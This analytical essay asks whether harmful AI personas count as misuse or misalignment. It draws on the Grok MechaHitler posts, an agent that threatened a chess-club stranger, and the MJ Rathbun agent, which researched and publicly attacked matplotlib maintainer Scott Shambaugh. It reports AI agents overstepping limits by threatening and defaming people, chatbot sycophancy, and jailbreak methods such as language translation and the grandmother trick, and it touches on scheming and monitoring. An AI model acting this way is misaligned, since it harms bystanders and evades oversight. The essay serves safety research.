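OpenAI lists three claims a developer might make to show that malicious users can't do severe harm: the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks; if it does help, monitoring catches the users before the damage becomes unacceptable; or the people with access won't use it for harm. DeepMind's list is similar and includes restricting users who often set off the monitors.

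Checking who the user was would not have prevented the pirate captain. The user had no history of abuse, would have passed any vetting, and could have truthfully said that he meant no harm. Shah and colleagues note that societies prevent deliberate harm partly by making it unappealing, for instance through the threat of prison. Such threats can't deter someone who doesn't expect to do harm.

Other measures on the same lists might well have worked. A monitor that read the agent's emails before they went out could have stopped the threat, whatever the agent's owner intended. Training a model to resist jailbreaks may also make it steadier with harmless users. But neither measure depends on the user being an adversary, because the monitor checks what the model writes and the training changes the model itself. Activation capping doesn't depend on it either, since it acts on the model's internal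 activity. The success of such measures is therefore poor evidence that the problem lies with users.

Classifying these cases as misuse could also mean that nobody tests for them. DeepMind's approach to misuse is to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with biological weapons. The company first tests whether a model has the capability and adds safeguards only if it does. Writing a threatening email or telling a deluded man that he is right requires no such capability. A developer could run every misuse test, find no dangerous capability, and still release a model that easily slips into these characters.

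The misuse label has a practical advantage when a particular prompt is spreading. Microsoft could patch the SupremacyAGI prompt quickly, without working out why Copilot could produce that character. Patching is a sensible way to deal with a known trick, but it is less useful when each user writes a different settings file or has a different long conversation, because there is no single prompt to patch.

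### Grok's MechaHitler posts

The Grok episode of July 2025 is harder to classify than the chess league or Brooks's conversations, because some users were deliberately provoking the chatbot and its developer had just changed it. *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how some of the worst exchanges started. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". An X user tagged Grok to ask which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok answered Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

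The question about a historical figure was leading, and the user who asked it may have hoped for that answer. But the user didn't ask Grok to play a Nazi, and used none of the usual jailbreak techniques. Other posts look more like misuse. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Grok’s Hate Speech Came From It Being ‘Too Eager’* reports that Grok also produced step-by-step instructions for breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a former Democratic politician, and raping him. It is hard to imagine that Grok did so without being asked.

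Some of the evidence counts against blaming users. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports that observers found antisemitic comments in threads where no user had clearly prompted them. According to CBS News, Grok wrote several times that it had been wrong about the apparently fictional Steinberg and then carried on, sometimes in the same conversation. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. A few clever prompts seem unlikely to explain that many repetitions, although many users may have been requesting the trope by then.

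Elon Musk, who owns xAI, at first gave something close to the misuse account. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated" (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). Even this partly describes the chatbot, since being too eager to please is a trait of Grok's. He later blamed a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok, according to PC Gamer.

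xAI's own explanation puts the cause on the company's side. In the statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, the company traced the problem to an update to code "upstream" of the bot and said that this was independent of the underlying language model. The update had brought back outdated code, which made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", in a phrase that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. (An unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions was xAI's explanation for a different incident in May, when the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects.)

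In the part of the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI said it had identified the instructions through experiments and "ablations", which means removing pieces to see what changes. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply just like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions had led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging, and had also made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already introduced in a thread, including hate speech.

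According to this explanation, users supplied the hateful tone and the company had told Grok to match it. The person who tagged Grok may not have set the tone, because the bot was also following earlier posts by other people in the thread.

In the same few days, over the weekend of July 4, xAI also edited Grok's published system prompt to tell it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on the morning of July 8 that Grok had recently told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". That night xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, but it isn't one of the three lines the company later blamed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much each change contributed.

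The company's changes probably mattered more than the users' behaviour. X had plenty of trolls before and after the update, but the flood of antisemitic posts coincided with the roughly 16 hours in which the old instructions were active. The comparison is imperfect, because Grok had already expressed doubts in May about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and the attention on July 8 probably attracted people who wanted to push it further. xAI also had a reason to prefer an explanation that cleared its language model, but it had an equally good reason to blame users, as Musk had done, and its statement mostly didn't blame them.

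The episode also makes it harder to apply the condition that misuse goes against the developer's wishes. xAI said that it intended Grok to give helpful and truthful replies, and presumably nobody there wanted it to praise Hitler. Yet the bot's instructions at the time were to match the tone of the posts around it and not to worry about giving offence. When a user goaded it into an offensive reply, it was to some extent following those instructions.

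None of the reported remedies was aimed at users. The Decoder reported that xAI took Grok offline temporarily, removed the instructions and rewrote the system prompt. The company also said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posts. This counts against the idea that the effective safeguards are those directed at users. It doesn't prove that users were blameless, because a developer can make a bot harder to provoke regardless of who is at fault.

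A few days later, xAI's newer model, Grok 4, sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. xAI explained in a second statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on July 15, that the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and found the viral posts about MechaHitler. xAI fixed this by changing the prompts again. The people who spread the meme had contributed indirectly to the answer, but the users who asked the question had only wanted to know the chatbot's name.

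## The case for calling it misalignment

If neither the user nor the developer wanted the harm, the model is the obvious place to look for the cause. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as cases where the AI system "knowingly causes harm" against its developer's intent. In their example, a system confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that pass its human overseers' checks. The category also includes scheming, in which a system hides its real goals from its overseers.

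OpenAI's "misaligned model" category depends on whether the model acts autonomously, not on what it knows, so it suits agents better than chatbots. The pirate captain's agent wrote and sent its threat unsupervised. ChatGPT took no action of its own during its weeks of conversation with Allan Brooks, who wrote to the computer scientists himself. DeepMind's definition could cover both cases, provided the model knew what it was doing.

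### What the model has to know

DeepMind's paper gives two versions of what the system must know. The main definition requires it to cause harm knowingly, while a diagram describes a system that takes actions "it knows the developer didn't intend". The pirate captain's agent could meet only the first if it predicted that the stranger would be frightened but did not consider what its developer wanted. The difference probably matters little for threats, since a model trained on much of the internet can presumably work out that no AI company wants its product to threaten people.

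A footnote makes the requirement much easier to meet. In it, Shah and colleagues say they use "a very expansive notion" of knowing for brevity, and that a more precise and complex definition comes later in the paper. Their notion covers a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias, as well as one that training has taught to "honestly believe" that its developer is mistaken and that some harmful action is good. The model also does not have to hide what it does, so misalignment in this sense is broader than deception.

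Flattery is well described as an instinctive bias. When people rank a model's answers during post-training, they may prefer answers that agree with them, and the model may learn to agree too readily. If that is why a chatbot confirms a user's delusions, the chatbot could be misaligned under this definition even though it never took on a malicious character.

The definition fits requested and configured characters less well. In the footnote's example, the model learned its harmful belief in training, but the pirate's belief that threats are fair play came from a settings file. The source of a belief probably shouldn't matter much, because training also determines how readily a model adopts a belief from a few lines of text. If it did matter, most characters that users write themselves would fall outside the definition.

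Some of these cases might be mistakes, which DeepMind's researchers treat as a separate risk area. A mistake occurs when a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the system did not know would result. In their example, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with mistakes.

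Whether a drifted persona is making a mistake depends on what the model could recognise. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, activation capping restored Qwen's caution, so the model must have been able to recognise the danger, although this doesn't establish that it did so when it gave the bad reply. Brooks's case is harder because a chatbot in 2025 may have been unable to tell that his mathematics was worthless, in which case its praise was at least partly a mistake. But it didn't need mathematics to notice that Brooks, a recruiter, was losing sleep over a supposed threat to all the world's encryption.

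### How the argument works

The argument for misalignment starts from the premise that developers want a model to behave acceptably under any input they can foresee. Shah and colleagues' plan, for example, includes training that makes a model "robustly do what we want". Pirate voices, combative personality files and long emotional conversations are all foreseeable. Suppose a model given such input does something harmful that the user didn't ask for, even though it could recognise the harm. Neither the user's wishes nor the developer's explain what it did. The remaining explanation is the way the model filled in the gaps in its instructions, which is a product of its training.

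A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, extends this argument to deliberate attacks. The author considers only plainly harmful requests, such as asking for a nerve agent recipe. The model can tell that its developer would disapprove of an answer, nobody rewarded such answers during training, and companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent them. Yet people have got past the safeguards by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or embedding it in a computer file format. The author concludes that training taught the models to refuse in familiar situations without teaching them the general rule against helping people cause serious harm. This is "inner misalignment", in which a model learns something that matches the developer's objective during training but departs from it when conditions change.

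In one respect, harmful characters that ordinary users bring out are better evidence of misalignment than jailbreaks. Someone could dismiss a jailbreak as a security weakness that an attacker found by trying many inputs, and the author has to answer that the models seem to know the rule they are breaking. Nobody attacked the model in the pirate captain's case, so that objection doesn't apply. But the rule is less clear than the one against nerve agent recipes, because a forceful complaint turns into a smear gradually.

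Some people who replied to the post objected that a model can be fooled without being misaligned. In one well-known trick, users told a chatbot that their late grandmother used to sing them a napalm recipe as a lullaby, and asked to hear it again. One commenter called an assistant that falls for this a "sucker" with sound values, since repeating a recipe the user already knows would do no harm if the story were true. This excuse works when the user has misled the model about the facts. The pirate captain's settings contained no false information about the stranger from the other chess club, so the agent had no mistaken belief that would have made the threat reasonable.

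The safeguards also give some support to the misalignment label. Shah and colleagues propose countering misalignment with better training, backed up by monitoring and access limits that treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider". For example, an agent that needs permission before it contacts strangers can't send them threats on its own, whatever its owner wrote in the settings. Other parts of the approach are meant for more deceptive systems. The researchers are wary of using a monitor's findings to train the model, for instance, because it might learn to hide its bad behaviour. Characters that users bring out mostly misbehave openly, so simpler precautions may be enough for them.

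### What the matplotlib agent was asked to do

A natural objection is that the model only followed its instructions. This is easiest to test when both the instructions and the model's actions are on record, as many are for the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

Willison noted that the agent, MJ Rathbun, was responding to an issue labeled "Good first issue", which described a possible minor speed improvement. Shambaugh closed the agent's code change, explaining that the issue was for human contributors. His project also requires a person who understands the code to be involved in any new contribution.

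Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log that the agent published on its own website, lists what it did next. It searched GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, for Shambaugh's past work and found at least seven accepted changes that improved performance. It used these to argue that he was a hypocrite, because one of his changes had produced a 25% speedup and its own would have produced a 36% speedup. It then wrote what the log calls a "scathing blog post". The log includes "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

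In his first account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the post claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". He says it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet.

The agent's owner later described its instructions in a statement that Shambaugh quotes in a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The owner told it to schedule its own reminders to check for replies, and to blog often so that the owner could read about its work instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner says they responded to the backlash only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed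 an open-source developer* reports that the owner called the project a "social experiment".

The table sets the agent's actions beside the closest instructions in the owner's statement and in its personality file, SOUL.md.

| What the agent did | Closest instruction |
|---|---|
| Published a post about the rejected code | Blog frequently about its work and document its dealings on GitHub |
| Disputed the rejection | "Push back when necessary" |
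| Searched for Shambaugh's past work and personal information | "Be resourceful", in a passage about reading files and searching before asking for help |
| Called him insecure and prejudiced | "Call things out", but also "Charm over cruelty" |
| Planned to record future incidents to build a case for AI contributors' rights | None |

The owner asked for a combative programmer with a blog, so an irritable public post about the rejection would have fit the instructions. But the instructions didn't mention investigating the person who rejected the code or speculating about his psychology. The agent also broke the first part of what the file called its only real rule, which was not to be an asshole. The objection explains the agent's tone and its use of the blog, but not the personal attack.

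Shambaugh describes the attack both as misaligned behaviour and as "aligned with its core truths". "Core truths" is the heading of the main part of the personality file. The two descriptions are compatible because DeepMind's definition refers to the developer's intent, and an agent can follow its owner's file closely while doing something that the model's developer trained it not to do. Following a user's instructions cannot always be enough to make a model aligned, because a model that gave a terrorist a nerve agent recipe would then be aligned.

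A defender of the objection might reply that the attack was a predictable result of the file. Shambaugh describes two versions of events that he finds most likely. In one, the owner wrote most of the file and then neglected the agent, and Shambaugh thinks the attack was predictable. This may be a good reason to criticise the owner, but it doesn't mean the owner asked for the attack. In the other version, the agent gradually rewrote the file itself, perhaps after absorbing material from Moltbook. The objection is then much weaker, because the agent would have written some of the instructions it followed.

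All of this assumes that the agent acted without direction. Shambaugh published the agent's activity data in another follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The data show that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and posted the attack eight hours in. It also wrote posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched and written them. This is good evidence that software did the work, but the owner could have sent it a message at any time during that period. One reader of Shambaugh's blog suspected this had happened because the attack didn't sound like the agent's other posts. The story's headline in AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) includes the word "allegedly".

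The attack is hard to classify as a mistake because the agent titled a section of its log "Counterattack" and called the post a "takedown". The model had therefore represented its action as an attack on a person. But the agent also presented the attack as a justified response to discrimination. This resembles the footnote's case of a model that honestly believes a harmful action is good, except that the belief may have come from the personality file. The invented details could still have been mistakes, since models often state false things without any sign of recognising them as false.

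It is also unclear which developer's intent the agent violated. The owner switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Any of those models might have written the post. Presumably no major developer wants its model to publish attacks on volunteers. But developers differ in how much they train their models to avoid this, and the failure would be more surprising in a heavily trained commercial model than in a free one with few safeguards.

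### When the model is playing a character

Another objection is that a character's behaviour doesn't belong to the model. A commenter on the jailbreaking post argued that only something with preferences can be aligned or misaligned. On this view, the characters have preferences, but the model that produces them has no single set of its own. Asking whether a model is aligned is then like asking whether the human race is left-handed. When a user brings out DAN, the rule-free character from the ChatGPT jailbreak, the helpful assistant is still aligned but isn't the character answering.

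The post's author replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Anyone who expects alignment to be easy must believe that developers can train a good character and that this character will stay in charge. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second belief. The commenter agreed and added that long emotional conversations with a vulnerable person can also displace the assistant. Their disagreement is largely about wording. The commenter would say that developers have an aligned assistant but can't rely on the model to keep presenting it, and the author would call that model misaligned.

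The objection would also apply to the assistant, which Marks and colleagues describe as something like a character in a story that the model writes. If a character's conduct never counts as the model's, then the assistant's good conduct doesn't count either, and no developer could claim to have aligned a model.

Shambaugh calls the point about role-play "true but irrelevant". He writes that if a man breaks into your house, it makes no difference whether the intruder is a career criminal or just trying out the life. A related argument compares the model with an actor. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't kill anyone, because the actor's own values still apply during the performance. But when an agent with access to a blog or an email account plays a character, it actually publishes whatever the character decides to publish.

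This suggests a workable boundary between fiction and conduct. If a user asks for a story with a blackmailer, the blackmailer's threats harm nobody, and a model that writes them well is doing what the user asked. The pirate captain's insults to members of the chess league are also part of a game, since the members know about it and enjoy it. But the stranger from the other club had not agreed to play, and the email would frighten him just as much in a neutral voice.

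Some people who worry mainly about AI catastrophes discount role-play for a different reason. In one forum discussion, a participant argued that truly dangerous systems will undermine human oversight because it helps them achieve their goals, not because they are playing villains. The participant said that a model playing a villain is still mostly imitating human text, so its abilities are probably limited to roughly human level, and that it isn't pursuing bad ends very effectively. Another participant answered that a character can have goals too, and that some goals are easier to achieve with more power. This participant also thought that developers have extra remedies when a character is the problem, such as changing which characters appear in the training text. The two disagreed about how dangerous these characters might become, but both could accept that a harmful character is misaligned.

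One way to distinguish the two kinds of behaviour is to ask whether the actions advance a goal or only continue a story. The attack on Shambaugh looks more like continuing a story. It was likely to antagonise the people who decide whether matplotlib accepts new code, and it followed the familiar pattern of an online callout. Within the same 59 hours the agent posted an apology, and it went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh instead thinks the agent was trying to bully its way into widely used software. The published record fits both interpretations, because an incompetent attempt at coercion would look much the same.

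### Whether trained and prompted characters are alike inside the model

The role-play objection assumes that a part a model plays for a user differs from a disposition that is really its own. If the difference were sharp, a model made malicious by retraining should look clearly different inside from one told to be malicious by a prompt. There are signs of both overlap and difference between the two.

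Retrained models often appear to be playing parts too. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, has studied models that turn malicious after retraining on insecure code. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, he says such a model is most likely playing a role. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its original o3-mini model sometimes mentioned that it was meant to be ChatGPT. After the model was retrained to give incorrect answers, its reasoning occasionally "misremembered" its role as that of a misaligned persona. If the standard laboratory examples of misalignment are a kind of role-play, calling something role-play isn't enough to show that it isn't misalignment.

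There is also evidence that prompts and training can act on the same internal representations. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that had learned a character in training became considerably easier to jailbreak when researchers activated that character with prompts matching its disposition. The prompts contained no role-play keywords, disguised wording or explicit requests for anything unsafe, so an ordinary user could conceivably write one by accident. But these models had already been trained on the character, so the result doesn't show that every villain a user can request already existed in the model as a disposition.

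The best evidence of a difference comes from Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They retrained four models on insecure code and, as controls, retrained copies of the same models on secure code. Each version then answered 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. It answered each question ten times as each of 100 personas, giving 30,000 answers per version.

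Training on insecure code made the personas cruder. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Personas also answered repeated questions less consistently. A measure of this consistency fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code, so much of the damage seems to come from retraining of any kind.

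Costa and Vicente then looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, as it prepared to play 1,000 different personas. They wanted to know along how many independent directions its internal activity varied from one persona to another, and measured this with the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if it is spread equally over ten. The version trained on insecure code had a lower ratio than both the original and the control, most clearly in the final layers. It apparently represented the personas in a less varied way.

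A prompt can't cause this kind of damage because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so harmful retraining seems to do something that asking a model to play a villain does not. Costa and Vicente also cite Li and colleagues, who found that the distance between a question and the retraining data helped predict how harmful a retrained model's answer would be. Models that were only told to be evil showed a different pattern, which counts against the idea that prompts and retraining both flip a single "evil" switch.

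These comparisons are indirect. Costa and Vicente studied how retrained models play assigned characters, but they didn't directly compare a prompted villain with a retrained one. Their internal analysis also used only one training run for each version. For now, role-play overlaps too much with a model's dispositions to be treated as separate from them, but given the differences, a prompted villain isn't proof of a malicious disposition that was there all along.

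### Whether every model would count as misaligned

If one harmful character is enough to make a model misaligned, the label seems to apply to every model, in which case it wouldn't help a developer decide what to release. Skilled users keep finding ways to bring such characters out of new models, and some theoretical work suggests that suitable prompts can make rare behaviour much more likely.

The sensible response is to treat misalignment as a matter of degree. Another commenter on the jailbreaking post suggested asking in what contexts and to what degree a model is misaligned, how it shifts to a misaligned persona, how bad that persona is and how long it lasts. Researchers already measure misalignment on a scale. Costa and Vicente had GPT-4o rate their models' answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment. The four original models averaged between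 88.8 and 93.3, and GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code. None of the original models averaged 100, but it would be a mistake to put them in the same category as the retrained GPT-4.1.

For characters that users bring out, a useful measure would also separate what the user asked for from what the model added. Let $A$ be the event that a model adds serious harm that its user did not request, and let $O$ be the set of situations that ordinary users can be expected to create. The rate of misaligned behaviour in ordinary use is then

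$$M = \sum_{s \in O} P(s)\,P(A \mid s)$$

where $P(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs. This has the same form as the earlier formula for harmful personas in general, but it gives a very different picture of the evidence. The persona jailbreaks, for all their high success rates, contribute almost nothing to $M$, because the users in those tests requested the harmful material. The Claude conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality are mostly relevant to $M$, since the count left out users with malicious intentions.

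A rate still leaves out how serious the harm is and how long the character lasts. The attack on Shambaugh needed very little provocation, only a personality file in plain English and one rejected code change. It harmed one person's reputation, and the agent apologised and made no further attacks, although it left the post online. A model would be more misaligned if it did the same with no personality file, and less misaligned if it did so only after thousands of carefully designed prompts.

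The measure depends heavily on what goes into $O$, and a developer could make its model look better by declaring the situations where it behaves badly unforeseeable. Excluding combative personality files on those grounds would be hard to justify. By February 2026, hundreds of thousands of personal computers had software for running agents, and an agent's owner could write such a file in a few minutes. Excluding a jailbreak that someone had refined over many attempts would be more reasonable. Long conversations with distressed people almost certainly belong in $O$, because developers can see them in their own traffic.

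## Mixed categories and proposals to drop the distinction

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind call their four risk areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and expect many real cases to be mixtures. In their example, a misaligned system gets a malicious person to help it smuggle its own weights out of the company. For mixed cases, they would mostly combine the safeguards from each area, and they leave open whether particular mixtures need something more.

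That example has two wrongdoers, so guarding against both makes sense. The pirate captain's threat, by contrast, came from a man who wanted jokes and a model whose wants are unclear. Combining safeguards could still help, since a developer can tolerate a few useless precautions, such as vetting users. But combining misuse and misalignment still leaves no category for harm without malice, so the advice is more useful for choosing safeguards than for describing what happened.

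*The Shadow Self* (2026) avoids choosing between misuse and misalignment by defining misalignment broadly enough to cover most of the alternatives. It sorts misaligned behaviour by where it starts: in the input, in training, in the model's limited abilities, or in faults elsewhere in the system around the model. An agent that obeys a request for hate speech counts as misaligned because of its input, although DeepMind would call the same event misuse. An agent that breaks a rule because it misread the rule is misaligned through limited ability, which is close to what DeepMind calls a mistake. This list of causes is useful for investigating a failure, but the pirate captain case has at least two of them, since the character came from the settings file and the readiness to act on it came from training. The scheme also applies the same label to an AI that helps a hacker and a chatbot that flatters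 its user, which loses the information about intent that the narrower labels carry.

### Arguments against the division itself

Grace (2020) argues in *Misalignment and misuse* that the problem is the assumption that a bad outcome reflects one party's values. She imagines a businessman, Bob, who can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. Bob suspects that if this continues, such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on many thriving 21st-century businesses.

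This outcome satisfies the AI systems' strange values, which sounds like misalignment. But Bob knowingly preferred it to a long human future in which his business did worse, which sounds like misuse. For the legislators who left the decision to him, it may have been an accident. Grace argues that the outcome required both misuse by Bob and misaligned AI, and that this would be a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

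The threat in the chess league also depended on both the man's settings and the model's tendency to act on them. But Bob foresaw the result and accepted it, whereas the man with the pirate captain foresaw nothing worse than some rude jokes, so there is little reason to call him a misuser.

One reply to Grace is that two causes can both be necessary and still be easy to tell apart. For example, a burglary may need both a burglar and an unlocked door. An investigator can ask separately what each party wanted and did. Her argument does show that the question "whose values caused this?" may have no single answer, and for the pirate captain the answer might be nobody's.

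Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to an older version of the division, in which misalignment counts as a kind of accident. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) He thinks both words are misleading, because "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm and "misuse" suggests that someone malicious got the result they wanted. Krueger expects something in between, in which people deploy AI recklessly because they will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

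The best defence of the division came from the comments. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to separate two disasters in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) kills everyone. In the first, the people who turned it on didn't want that, and in the second they did. He said newcomers tend to assume he means the second, however often he insists he means the first. Rob Bensinger thought the words might be poor but the concepts were natural. He also proposed counting a mixed case as an accident when the person's wishes made no difference to the result, as with a would-be dictator who fails to align his AI.

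Other commenters argued that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another commenter, zeshen, defended the distinction because it helps people decide how to prevent harm. For example, better safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, while preventing school shootings calls for better laws and security.

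Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and that his main objection was to treating the two words as the only options. Byrnes came to agree with him on the second point. Byrnes described a war in which each country's AGI does what its generals want and the fighting kills everyone. He wouldn't necessarily call either side a bad actor.

The defence seems right that people's intentions matter and that an investigator can often discover them. It is harder to apply to chatbots because it leaves unclear whose intentions count. Bensinger asks what the developers intended, so a hacker tricking a chatbot into writing attack code would count as unintended, along with accidents. Byrnes asks what was intended by whoever turned the system on, who in the pirate captain case is the man in the chess league. DeepMind defines misuse by what the user wanted and the developer didn't. Many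 cases also fall into Krueger's middle ground, arguably including that of the owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the choice of person part of the problem. The paper borrows a model from economics in which a "principal", such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who may not serve the principal's interests. Misalignment can then arise in three ways:

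- The system's formal objective differs from what the principal really wants.
- The principal can't see or check what the system is doing.
- Different people with a stake in the system want different things.

LaCroix argues that fixing one of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the others. All three apply, at least loosely, to the pirate captain. The man used a few lines about a hot-tempered captain as a proxy for his real aim, which was to amuse the members. He didn't see the emails before they went out. The stranger from the other club had a stake in the agent's behaviour but no say in it. Even a perfect description of the man's sense of humour would not have protected the stranger if that humour had been cruel.

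This diagnosis is good, but it works poorly as a rule for sorting incidents, because almost any product that benefits one group while harming another would count as misaligned. LaCroix argues that institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and doesn't aim to sort incidents.

The most radical proposal is to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo (2024) suggests this in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that he called a provocation. He argues that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something on their own. These systems will then behave much like an agent that chose a bad goal for itself, and only the first step will differ.

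Ngo supports this with pairs of similar technical problems. Monitoring an AI and monitoring its users require much of the same equipment. A system that switches to pursuing a hidden goal resembles one with a backdoor, since in both cases certain inputs radically change the system's behaviour. Hidden messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, since in both cases a model receives an input that makes it do something bad.

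He also thinks the labels are too coarse for policy. People usually treat biological weapons as a terrorist threat, which is a reason to keep powerful models out of public hands. But in his view, states have built most of the worst biological weapons and will have the models anyway, so someone worried about states might want open models to help with defence. Likewise, a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

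The persona experiments support Ngo's technical point fairly well. The activation capping that Lu and colleagues tested worked whether or not the user was hostile.

The obvious reply is that the first step sometimes determines which safeguards can work. Closing accounts may stop a fraudster, but it would not have helped Allan Brooks. As a replacement, Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, regardless of who is in charge. The term fits terrorist groups and law-breaking companies, but it would leave out the case of a man who runs a chess league with a rude email agent, because he isn't trying to grab power.

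### Mistakes, malfunctions and structural risk

If neither misuse nor misalignment fits a drifted persona, a third label might. Brooks's case meets only part of DeepMind's definition of "mistakes". He neither asked for the harm nor intended it, as the definition requires, but the sequence of outputs must also be short enough that the surrounding circumstances hardly change in the meantime, and his conversation went on for weeks.

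A mistake also requires that the system didn't know about the harm. Shah and colleagues define this more precisely by separating intrinsic reasons for an output from extrinsic ones. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the model or its training. The model needn't be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a simple detector, to find it in the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. In their example, a system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't said so. This is a mistake because the harm depended on something nobody had told the system.

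A drifted persona usually has the relevant facts, because the user described them in the conversation. Lu and colleagues' measurement of distance from the assistant is also much like the probe that the definition requires, and it predicted harmful answers moderately well. So drift mostly looks intrinsic, which would make it misalignment.

Two passages in DeepMind's paper also suggest that behavior a user brings out can be misalignment. The paper lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as an example of misalignment. It cites a test in which users said whether they liked an argument before a model commented on it, and the model's verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time. One possible intrinsic reason is that part of the model detects how the user feels and adjusts the verdict to match. The paper also warns that some contexts may activate undesirable goals in a system that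 has harmless ones elsewhere, which comes close to describing a harmful persona. Individual errors in these cases can still count as mistakes rather than misalignment.

"Malfunction" is a broader category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, groups emerging risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include reliability failures, such as fabricated information and misleading advice, and loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malfunctions as AI systems failing or operating "outside intended parameters".

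Brooks could have closed the window, so his chatbot was not out of control in that sense, but it did give misleading advice and presumably operated outside what its developer intended. The category therefore fits, and applying it doesn't require settling what the model knew or whether a character can want anything. However, it offers little guidance on the remedy. Writing faulty code and telling a frightened man he has broken the world's encryption are both malfunctions, but training the model to write better code would fix only the first.

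The categories in this scheme can also overlap. The same report discusses AI companions under systemic risks, as a threat to human autonomy. These apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. An investigator who looked only at Qwen's promise to stay with a lonely user forever would call it a malfunction, while someone studying a million similar conversations might call the pattern systemic.

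Structural risk, the last candidate, goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They thought that discussing risks as accidents or misuse focuses on the last link in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. In structural cases, changing one party's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

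Their best example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, which at first looked like a failure of computer vision. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

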